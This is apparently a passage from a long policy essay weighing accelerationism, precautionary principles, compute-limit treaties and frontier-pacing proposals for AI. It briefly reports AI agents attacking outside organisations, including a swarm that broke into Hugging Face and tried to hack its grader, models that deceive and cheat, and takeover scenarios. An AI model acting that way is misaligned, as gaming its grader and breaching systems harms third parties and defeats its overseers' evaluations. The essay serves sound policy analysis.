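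Verdon can avoid this objection by arguing from survival. "Acceleration or death are the only two options," he wrote, because he thinks a civilisation that stops growing will be stuck on one fragile planet. This is a practical argument that doesn't depend on the universe having a will. It does depend on speed making survival more likely, which his opponents deny. They can also agree that people should settle space eventually and still want to spend some years on safety first.

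It is also unclear who would survive. The notes state "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence may as well run on machines, and Verdon calls himself a post-humanist. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's critical post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* considers it a smear to say that Verdon would accept AI killing everyone, since Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness is worth less. Both founders have also said that they support alignment work. But a world full of conscious machines and no people would meet Verdon's stated standard, and the notes simply assume that conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones.

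The idea of capitalism as a kind of intelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Land, whom the notes credit in a footnote. Land, whose work influenced the anti-democratic neoreactionary movement, has written about the supposedly inevitable "disintegration of the human species" once AI improves enough. Andreessen borrows Land's "techno-capital machine" but insists that it works for people. Verdon is closer to Land because he accepts that machines may replace biological humans, but he presents this as growth and expects civilisation to flourish.

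They also differ over how open the future is. Andreessen ends his manifesto by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is not predetermined and that everyone is responsible for it. This fits Kay's slogan well. The notes describe e/acc as having "faith in the dynamical adaptation process", which is closer to the view that the future happens to people and they should go along with it.

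Many supporters don't rely on e/acc's thermodynamic cosmology. The investor Nick Davidov told Dodds that e/acc means helping society grow so that it can afford to fix the problems progress causes. Objections to the thermodynamics therefore don't refute his view, or the views of most founders and investors who put "e/acc" in their online names.

### Who would hold the controls

The notes also argue that central control slows progress because it makes everyone do the same thing. The biologist Ronald Fisher showed that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half the firms in an industry grow by 20 percent a year and the other half don't grow at all. After a year the growing firms have about 55 percent of the business, up from half, so the industry's average growth rate rises. If every firm had grown by 10 percent, the average would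 have stayed the same. Andreessen reaches a similar conclusion from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that planners lack the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers.

Fitness here only means the ability to spread, though, and a product that hooks its users can spread as fast as one that helps them. Accelerationists answer that markets correct this, because customers leave companies that serve them badly. That works much better when the harm falls on customers than when it falls on other people.

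Advocates of speed also fear what a central authority would do with AI. Andreessen expects AI to become the control layer for everything, so he thinks whoever decides what it may do or say will have enormous power. Verdon, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at "zero or near zero", prefers many competing systems. According to Truthdig, accelerationists would rely on a thousand good AIs to guard against one dangerous one.

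Having more systems can also increase the risk. Suppose that 1,000 independent systems each have a one in a thousand chance per year of starting a catastrophe. If nothing can stop them, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 63 percent. If the other systems could stop nine attempts in ten, it would fall to about 10 percent. The risk therefore depends largely on whether defence can keep up with attack, which competition alone doesn't guarantee. But accelerationists are right that central control carries its own danger, because nobody can stop a single authority that is mistaken or corrupt.

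Their best-known objection to regulation is that it protects the largest firms, a problem economists call regulatory capture. Andreessen compares it to Prohibition, America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s. As Fortune (2023) summarises him, the Baptists sincerely believed that drink was ruining the country, while the bootleggers stood to get rich by selling it illegally. In AI, the Baptists are people who really fear the technology, and the bootleggers are companies that want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. He points to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and says that the same banks are now much larger. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* argues that advocacy groups, too, often help entrench the incumbents.

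People's motives for warning about AI, or for dismissing the warnings, don't show whether it is dangerous. Andreessen concedes that it is not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", but a few paragraphs later he says that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and compares their movement to a cult. His own motives can be questioned too, since his firm, a16z, invests in technology companies and may profit when they face fewer rules. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that e/acc comforts highly paid researchers whose work puts other people out of jobs. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both effective altruism and e/acc as a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's usual impulses.

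But the argument about capture doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Andreessen says that the bootleggers benefit even when the Baptists are sincere and correct. Read this way, the argument is a serious prediction about the effects of rules, and it gives lawmakers a reason to keep compliance cheap for small developers and to watch who drafts the rules. If the danger is real, however, a law that also helps large companies could still be much better than no law.

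### Against pacing, September 2026

The charge came up again when Amodei called for the industry to pace itself. Asianet Newsable reports that Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the idea self-serving. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from a slowdown because competitors were catching up with them, and that talk of danger was useful "hype & puffery" for companies preparing to go public.

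Whether slowing down helps the leading companies depends on the kind of slowdown. Licences and expensive tests burden small firms most, as Burry's argument requires. A limit on capability hurts the leaders at first, because it holds them back while others catch up. For the same reason, Anthropic's later decision to delay its own training run fits Burry's theory poorly, unless the company expected others to follow.

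David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI until March 2026, also suspected the companies of seeking regulatory capture, but he did not dismiss the danger. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if their unreleased models were really dangerous, and told them, "You guys are the frontier." He objected to their demanding favourable regulation in return, which he thought could amount to "blackmail of the public and the political system". Whether a company will slow down without such a demand is a better test of sincerity than Burry's, because the company would be acting at its own expense. The test is hard to pass, though, because two companies that slow down can't make the others do the same.

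Trump gave different reasons, saying that critics were describing scenarios that "won't happen" and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". Andreessen also wants American strength, but he sees it as one of many benefits of technology. If China slowed down too, someone who cared only about the lead would have much less reason to hurry, but Andreessen would still object that people were dying for lack of better medicine.

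Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposed an industry-wide slowdown, for reasons that don't depend on e/acc's philosophy. Huang agrees that a worried company should slow itself down, so he and Amodei disagree partly about whether one company's fears about its models are a reason for every other company to wait.

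## The case for precaution

Supporters of precaution think that an unproven danger can be bad enough to justify making everyone wait, including companies that don't believe in it. The idea comes from environmental and health policy, where governments often waited for proof that came too late. Regulators disregarded warnings about asbestos because nobody had shown that it caused lung disease, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. By the time scientists had established the link, it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

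### A threat, some evidence and a response

A precautionary principle is a rule with three parts: a threat, the level of evidence needed to act on it, and a response. For example, a town might decide that if one sound study suggests a factory's waste is poisoning the lake, the factory must stop dumping until further tests are finished. The rule would be weaker if it required three studies or called only for monitoring.

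The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. It says that when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, this would stop a government from rejecting a cheap safety test merely because nobody had proved the models dangerous. The government could still reject a moratorium as too expensive, so many accelerationists could tolerate the rule.

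The Wingspread Statement is much stronger. At a 1998 conference, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote that people should take precautions when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. As Sunstein notes in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, strong versions are not limited to serious or irreversible damage. Under such a rule, an AI company would have to show that its next model was safe before training it. Max More's proactionary principle puts the burden on those who oppose the activity, though both texts include doing nothing among the options decision-makers should consider.

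The philosopher Hans Jonas argued for caution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought that people deciding about a powerful technology should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one, which he called a "heuristic of fear". He reasoned that people could once learn from their mistakes because the mistakes were small and local, but the effects of modern technology accumulate, spread across the world and may be impossible to undo. Jonas accepted that people might have to risk everything to escape a catastrophe, but he thought they should not risk humanity's existence to improve a life that was already tolerable.

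Critics of this idea say people who always discount good news will end up with a false picture of the world. One answer is to separate what people believe from what they do. A scientist should weigh reassuring and worrying studies evenly, but a regulator whose job is to prevent harm can reasonably act on the worrying ones. Similarly, someone can believe her house won't burn down and still insure it.

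### Sunstein's objection

House insurance is an easy case because the premium is small and buying it puts nobody in danger. Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, thinks few real decisions are like this. His *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. If a regulator keeps a new drug off the market, she protects patients from its side effects, but other patients may die of the disease it treats. The strong version therefore forbids her both to approve the drug and to withhold it.

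The same thing happens with AI. A developer cannot prove that its next model will not cause a catastrophe, so the strong version forbids training it. But a moratorium could also do serious harm by delaying a cancer treatment, giving dangerous powers to the agency that enforces it, or leaving the field to a secret laboratory that takes no care. Its supporters cannot prove that it won't, so the strong version forbids the moratorium too. It also forbids slowing down without stopping, which carries some of both risks.

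Sunstein attributes the popularity of the precautionary principle to how people think about risk. They dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, notice dangers that come easily to mind, and often ignore how unlikely a frightening outcome is. A person who has seen films about killer robots can picture an AI disaster, but not the patients who died because a drug was never invented. The same habits may also lead people to dismiss human extinction too easily, because no one remembers one. Sunstein's psychology explains why people overlook some risks, but not which risk of AI is larger.

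He thinks some precautions make sense, such as spending money to guard against a small chance of disaster, but he objects to a rule that provides no way to compare one danger with another. Anyone who wants to apply precaution to AI therefore needs a rule for deciding which dangers matter most.

### A narrower rule

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed one in 2006. He started from maximin, the rule that people should choose the option with the best worst case. On its own, maximin can lead to silly choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that pays 7 or 6 with one that pays 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst result is 6 rather than 5. If each option has a 99 percent chance of its higher payment, their expected values are 6.99 and 14.90, and hardly anyone would choose the first.

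Gardiner therefore limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

This largely answers Sunstein's objection, because an ordinary loss from caution no longer rules out the cautious option. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle captures people's intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a handful of different precautionary practices captures them better. Even if that is right, Gardiner's conditions help show where people disagree about AI.

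Advanced AI meets the condition about probabilities fairly clearly. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. Geoffrey Hinton estimates 10 to 20 percent within three decades, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). Verdon, of e/acc, puts the risk at or near zero. Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, because nobody has built a superintelligence.

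The argument for caution might not depend on the probabilities being unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends the precautionary principle as a way of avoiding risk. On that view, even if every expert agreed that the chance of extinction was exactly 10 percent, people could still reasonably give the worst outcome extra weight.

It is harder to say whether the threat is realistic. The agents that attacked outside organisations in 2026 showed that AI systems can do serious things their developers don't want. The claim that a system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it still rests on argument. The philosopher David Resnik, who also limits precaution to plausible threats, would accept support from analogy and from how well a hypothesis fits with other knowledge. AI risk has some support from analogy, since humans have driven less capable species to extinction.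 That seems enough to make the threat realistic, though not enough to make it likely.

Almost everyone agrees that extinction is unacceptable. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a 2026 Irish Times column, argues that rogue agents taking over large parts of the internet would be reason enough to slow down, even without a risk of extinction. But people could eventually recover from such a takeover, so it is a weaker reason than extinction for giving up large benefits.

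Accelerationists mainly deny the condition about gains. Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cost lives, and to someone with a fatal disease, today's medicine is not an acceptable minimum. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the related point that everyone alive today will die anyway if nobody builds superintelligence. Jonas's distinction doesn't settle this, because a patient who wants a cure is trying to escape something terrible, not to improve an already tolerable life.

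Supporters of a ban reply that people can have most of the medicines without superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who backs a prohibition, wants powerful AI tools that cure diseases, but not autonomous machines that nobody can control. If specialised tools can provide most of the cures, superintelligence adds much less that anyone needs, and Gardiner's condition comes close to being true. But if the cures require superintelligence, the condition is false for people who will die waiting for them. Under Gardiner's rule, a good deal depends on how much specialised tools can do. Nobody knows this, so the rule does not settle the dispute.

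An accelerationist might also complain that maximin ignores what people lose by waiting. The minimax regret rule counts those losses. Someone using it compares each option with the best one available for each way the world might turn out, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In an invented example, waiting is worth 60 whatever happens, and building is worth 100 if AI is safe and minus 1,000 if it isn't. Waiting could fall short by at most 40 and building by as much as 1,060, so the rule favours waiting. Counting lost benefits therefore doesn't automatically favour speed. The answer would change if waiting could also end in disaster, for example if a ban led to a permanent dictatorship.

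### From a pause to a prohibition

Tegmark's open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, explained in TIME why he had not signed. He thought the pause would be better than nothing, but he also thought the letter understated the danger. In his view, the important thresholds lie beyond human intelligence and may not be obvious, so a laboratory could cross one without noticing.

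The laboratories did not pause. Musk, who had signed, announced a new AI company that July. When employees of frontier companies published another appeal in 2026, an opinion writer in Deseret News (2026) observed that none of the earlier ones had made "the slightest difference". That seems right about model training, but campaigners did change their demands. A six-month pause would end whether or not anyone had learned how to make AI safe, and their later proposals mostly replaced the time limit with conditions.

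In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods remotely like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well on the training tasks, rather than by programming its goals directly. Nobody can read from those numbers what the system will pursue in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with goals that its makers didn't intend. It would then use the world's resources for those goals, and people would be unable to stop it. Because a failure would kill everyone, its makers could not correct the mistake and try again.

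If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and nobody needs a precautionary principle to oppose it. Precaution matters to readers who think the argument might be right but doubt some of its steps, such as the claim that training will produce badly wrong goals or that developers will get no useful warning from weaker systems. A reader who still gives the argument a 10 percent chance of being right has to decide what a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies.

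The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Max Tegmark leads, released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, as Asia Times reported. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to remain in place until two conditions hold. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), gives them as:

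1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and
2. firm public support for going ahead.

More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon also signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said that the proposal was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the prohibition would be open-ended, as a moratorium is.

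The institute also published a poll of Americans in which 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the present lack of regulation. Tegmark concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. These answers don't establish that, because a person can want more regulation without opposing the race, and some respondents may have had no opinion. The 64 percent figure is better evidence of support for his campaign, though the campaign itself released the poll.

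The idea has since reached Congress. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

### What a ban would forbid

The statement's main practical difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so a company might not know when to stop, even if a law banned building one. In November 2025, four MIRI researchers tried to solve this with a draft treaty, presented in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would limit the amount of computing used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

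| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

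These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The limit on chips supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP at full speed, and about four at half speed, which is more realistic. But they could reach 10^22 FLOP in one to two weeks, so a small unmonitored cluster could carry out training that legally requires approval. The chip limit therefore prevents very large training runs much more effectively than medium-sized ones.

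Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, which they concede is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. If that continued for four years, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that takes 81 times as much computing today. A single invention can also bring a sudden gain. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The draft would therefore forbid research that advances towards superintelligence and allow only approved techniques in monitored training runs.

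The draft puts the burden of proof on developers, much as the Wingspread Statement does. If someone breaks the limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that the person is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues justify the strict rules partly by saying that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 percent, far more than regulators tolerate in the nuclear industry. The comparison is inexact because engineers can test many parts of a reactor and study how often they fail, whereas the 10 percent is a judgment about something that doesn't exist yet.

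Their reasons for acting early don't depend on that number. Nobody can reliably predict at what scale a dangerous ability will appear, so a limit that looks safe may turn out to be too high. Preventing the training of a dangerous model is also easier than controlling one that already exists, because once it exists, inspectors have to watch how people use it as well as how they train new ones. Meanwhile the number of chips keeps growing, and governments may start to build secret facilities.

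### Stopping now

David Krueger, a Montreal researcher who wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium, thinks the danger is already close. In January he wrote in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) that extinction could be more likely than not. In September he welcomed Amodei's call for pacing but told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, that such plans were "not going far enough, fast enough".

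Many safety researchers would rather stop AI development later, when they will have more advanced models to study and to help with the work. In *Stop AI Now*, Krueger compares AI development to a train heading into fog where there may be a cliff. He says stopping later works only if people know where the edge is, brake before they reach it and keep the brakes working until then. If each of these had an independent 70 percent chance of going right, all three would go right about 34 percent of the time.

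Krueger's own plan also requires several steps. The American government has to decide to stop AI, then reach an agreement with China, and then the rest of the world has to join. If each step has the same 70 percent chance, the plan has about a 34 percent chance of success, which makes it doubtful too. He does have a good reason to start early, since negotiations take a long time and AI companies are growing richer in the meantime.

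In a shorter essay, *Stop AI*, Krueger admits that nobody knows whether the disasters he fears will happen, but says this "just means we shouldn't risk it". This is the strong precautionary principle, and Sunstein's objection applies to it because stopping AI carries risks too. One reader complained that Krueger seemed to want to dismantle the entire supply chain for computing, and feared that society would lose its ability to make technological progress. Krueger needs to show both that the risks of AI are large and that the risks of stopping are smaller or easier to reverse.

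The MIRI draft avoids part of the reader's objection by letting existing chips keep running under inspection. Scher and colleagues recognise that this would give other countries less time to respond to a violation than a stricter ban would. A country with working chips might build a superintelligence quickly, whereas one that had to rebuild the industry first might need a decade or more.

### Enforcing a ban and ending it

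To enforce the draft treaty, governments would have to find the world's AI chips, inspect data centres and keep track of the researchers who know how to build frontier models. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are a few thousand to tens of thousands of these researchers, and want officials to interview them. Countries could impose sanctions on anyone who broke the rules, and could escalate to disrupting the work in other ways. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent world tyranny, which would itself be an existential risk. It also argues that since governments don't pause most new technologies, the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to pause this one.

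Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and control exports of sensitive technology. This reply is strong if superintelligence is only a few years away, but if it is a long way off, people would live with the drawbacks of surveillance for decades to prevent a concentration of power that might not have happened in that time.

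Monitoring could also become more intrusive as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a dangerous model fell by two-thirds every year, inspectors who began by watching clusters of 16 H100s would, after three years, have to watch anyone who owned a single chip. Partly to prevent this, Scher and colleagues want to limit research, which would mean supervising a fairly small number of specialists now rather than perhaps having to monitor ordinary people's computers later. Supervising specialists doesn't remove the danger of abuse, but it gives most people a good deal of protection from it. A country could also break the rules in secret, as Krueger acknowledged in an interview reported by Takvim's *Yapay zekayı durdurmalıyız*.

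Another objection is that the ban might never end. The Statement on Superintelligence requires a broad scientific consensus before the ban is lifted, but experts' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to more than 50%. This disagreement is a large part of the case for a ban, because it shows that the estimates are unreliable, but it also prevents the consensus that would end the ban. The MIRI draft suggests more specific conditions, such as an alignment field that has solved problems successfully for years. Meeting them would require a great deal of research during the ban, so *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint but argues that safety researchers should not give up technical work to campaign for it.

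Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end or relax an AI treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most instead have rules for a country that wants to leave early. Finke thinks that a good condition for relaxing an AI treaty should track the level of risk and be easy to verify, but these aims conflict. Everyone can tell when ten years have passed, for example, but not whether AI has become safe. Companies could also spend those ten years preparing to race as soon as the treaty expired.

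His solution is to begin with a fixed term and set up a new organisation to decide, when the term ends, what developers must achieve before they can go further. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. These provisions make an endless ban less likely, but they also make the ban easier to escape.

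Supporters of a moratorium can still argue that it is the easier mistake to correct, because governments can lift a ban that has lasted ten years too long, but nobody can reverse human extinction. This argument holds only if the people who enforce the ban eventually give up their powers. Even then, lifting the ban would not help anyone who had died during those ten years of a disease that AI would have cured.

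## The case for building at a controlled pace

Many people want advanced AI built but oppose both a race to build it and a ban. They think the amount of harm AI does will depend largely on the order in which inventions arrive and how much time people have to study each one.

### Which inventions come first

Nick Bostrom proposed an early version of this idea in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He doubted that anyone could reliably prevent a technology with large commercial potential in a world of many independent powers, but he thought people could influence how quickly different technologies arrived, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, a government worried about engineered viruses could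 fund vaccines and air filters now and withhold money from experiments that make viruses more contagious. Both kinds of knowledge might eventually exist, but the vaccines would come first. Bostrom remarked that how far "we" can do this depends on how one defines "we", and Kay's slogan has the same difficulty.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned the idea into an answer to e/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, or defensive acceleration. Like the accelerationists, he fears central control, and he wants people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, so that nobody needs a powerful authority for protection. Verdon's plan to rely on many competing AI systems works only if defence keeps up with attack, which d/acc is meant to ensure.

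The idea is harder to apply to AI than to viruses, because one general system can serve both attack and defence. A model that finds flaws in software helps the software's owner repair them and a criminal exploit them. A developer can favour defence by giving software owners the model a few months early, but that won't help if the model itself escapes control. Buterin recognised the difficulty, and in a follow-up in January 2025 he suggested that if milder measures were not enough, governments should have a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

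### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, when no such brake existed, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to back international work on the technical and regulatory "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Someone could sign it without thinking it was already time to slow down. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, who also signed, warned that the plan would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

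Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should start slowing down. One reason was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The other was the July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

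He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to use the time now, but next year's models will presumably be more instructive still, so the same reasoning could always justify building one more generation before stopping to study it.

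His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
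3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors inside some banks. The evaluators wouldn't slow development themselves, but without them nobody outside a company could tell whether it was keeping a promise to slow down. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China during the talks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

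In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the suggestion came from Amodei, whose company was ahead of its competitors.

### A law for frontier companies

By November Amodei was asking for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements that he thinks American legislation should contain. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

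- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks when they begin to train a new frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** A government agency, or outsiders it has approved, tests the models. The agency can stop a release, or training and use inside the company, if the risk to society is unacceptable.
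- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators get the access described in the September plan.
- **A waiting period.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and the agency can extend the wait.
- **Standards that rise with capability.** The agency can stop the training or deployment of a model that lacks the safeguards its abilities call for.

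These rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) repeats the complaint that compliance costs could protect established firms. That complaint is weaker here than it is against rules for the whole industry, because a start-up that trains small models would not have to comply. But a start-up that caught up with Anthropic would face the full costs just as it became a serious rival.

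The Frontier Act, a bill already before Congress, had some of the same elements. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a Republican and a Democrat introduced the bill in July. It would let the government license independent assessors and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". In September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

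Amodei still rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. His worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that they don't join. A pause would delay the benefits, but it might still be worthwhile. His case therefore depends heavily on his belief that people can build AI safely. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully they build it. That is surely right, but it doesn't follow that anyone yet knows how to make the risk small.

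### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this framework without waiting for a law. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are following. Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay and that it would last longer if the work wasn't good enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

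People outside Anthropic cannot check how long its delay is, because they never saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint and adds that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in October, in the documents for its stock-market listing. The blogger still believes Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

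Anthropic is also trying a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how short the wait is. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of real danger. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the proposed law, add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower half of the "year or two" that Amodei said he wanted. These totals are upper limits on the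 delay, because a company can use an older model to help improve its next one while it waits.

### A limit on how smart AI may become

A waiting period slows progress but doesn't limit how capable AI eventually becomes. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman also want companies to show that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

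They suggest setting the thresholds using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20, and a better model that gives it one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is useful as a warning signal because a developer can calculate it with little computation while a model is still in training, before anyone has worked out what the model can do.

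Perplexity is a poor way to compare AI with people, though. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than people at guessing the next word, and those models were plainly not superintelligent. Later training can teach a model to carry out long tasks on a computer without making it better at predicting text. A perplexity threshold could miss that gain, so the other evaluations matter a good deal, and OpenAI does not specify them.

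OpenAI has a more concrete proposal for the first threshold, which would depend mainly on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If every company had to solve this problem before building a more capable model, the rule could delay AI development for much longer than 90 days. OpenAI has not said how much monitorability would be enough, and Altman calls the whole proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

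### What an inspector would have to see

The AI Futures Project has suggested four more precise ways to control a laboratory's pace. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) works out what a regulator would have to observe to enforce them.

| Method | Example | What an inspector must observe |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause on improving frontier models | All computing power serves customers | That no computing power trains or improves models |
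| Minimum shares of computing power | 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | How the company classifies its computing, and the safety research it publishes |
| A lag on the models used for AI research | Nine months | Which model the researchers use |
| A maximum level of risk | A 1 percent existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

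The pause looks simplest to inspect, but if all computing power goes to serving customers, safety researchers lose theirs too. Such a pause would delay dangerous models without doing much to make them safer. Amodei's reasons for slowing down better support a pause that gives the freed computing power to safety research. The inspector would then have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and the two often overlap. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant.

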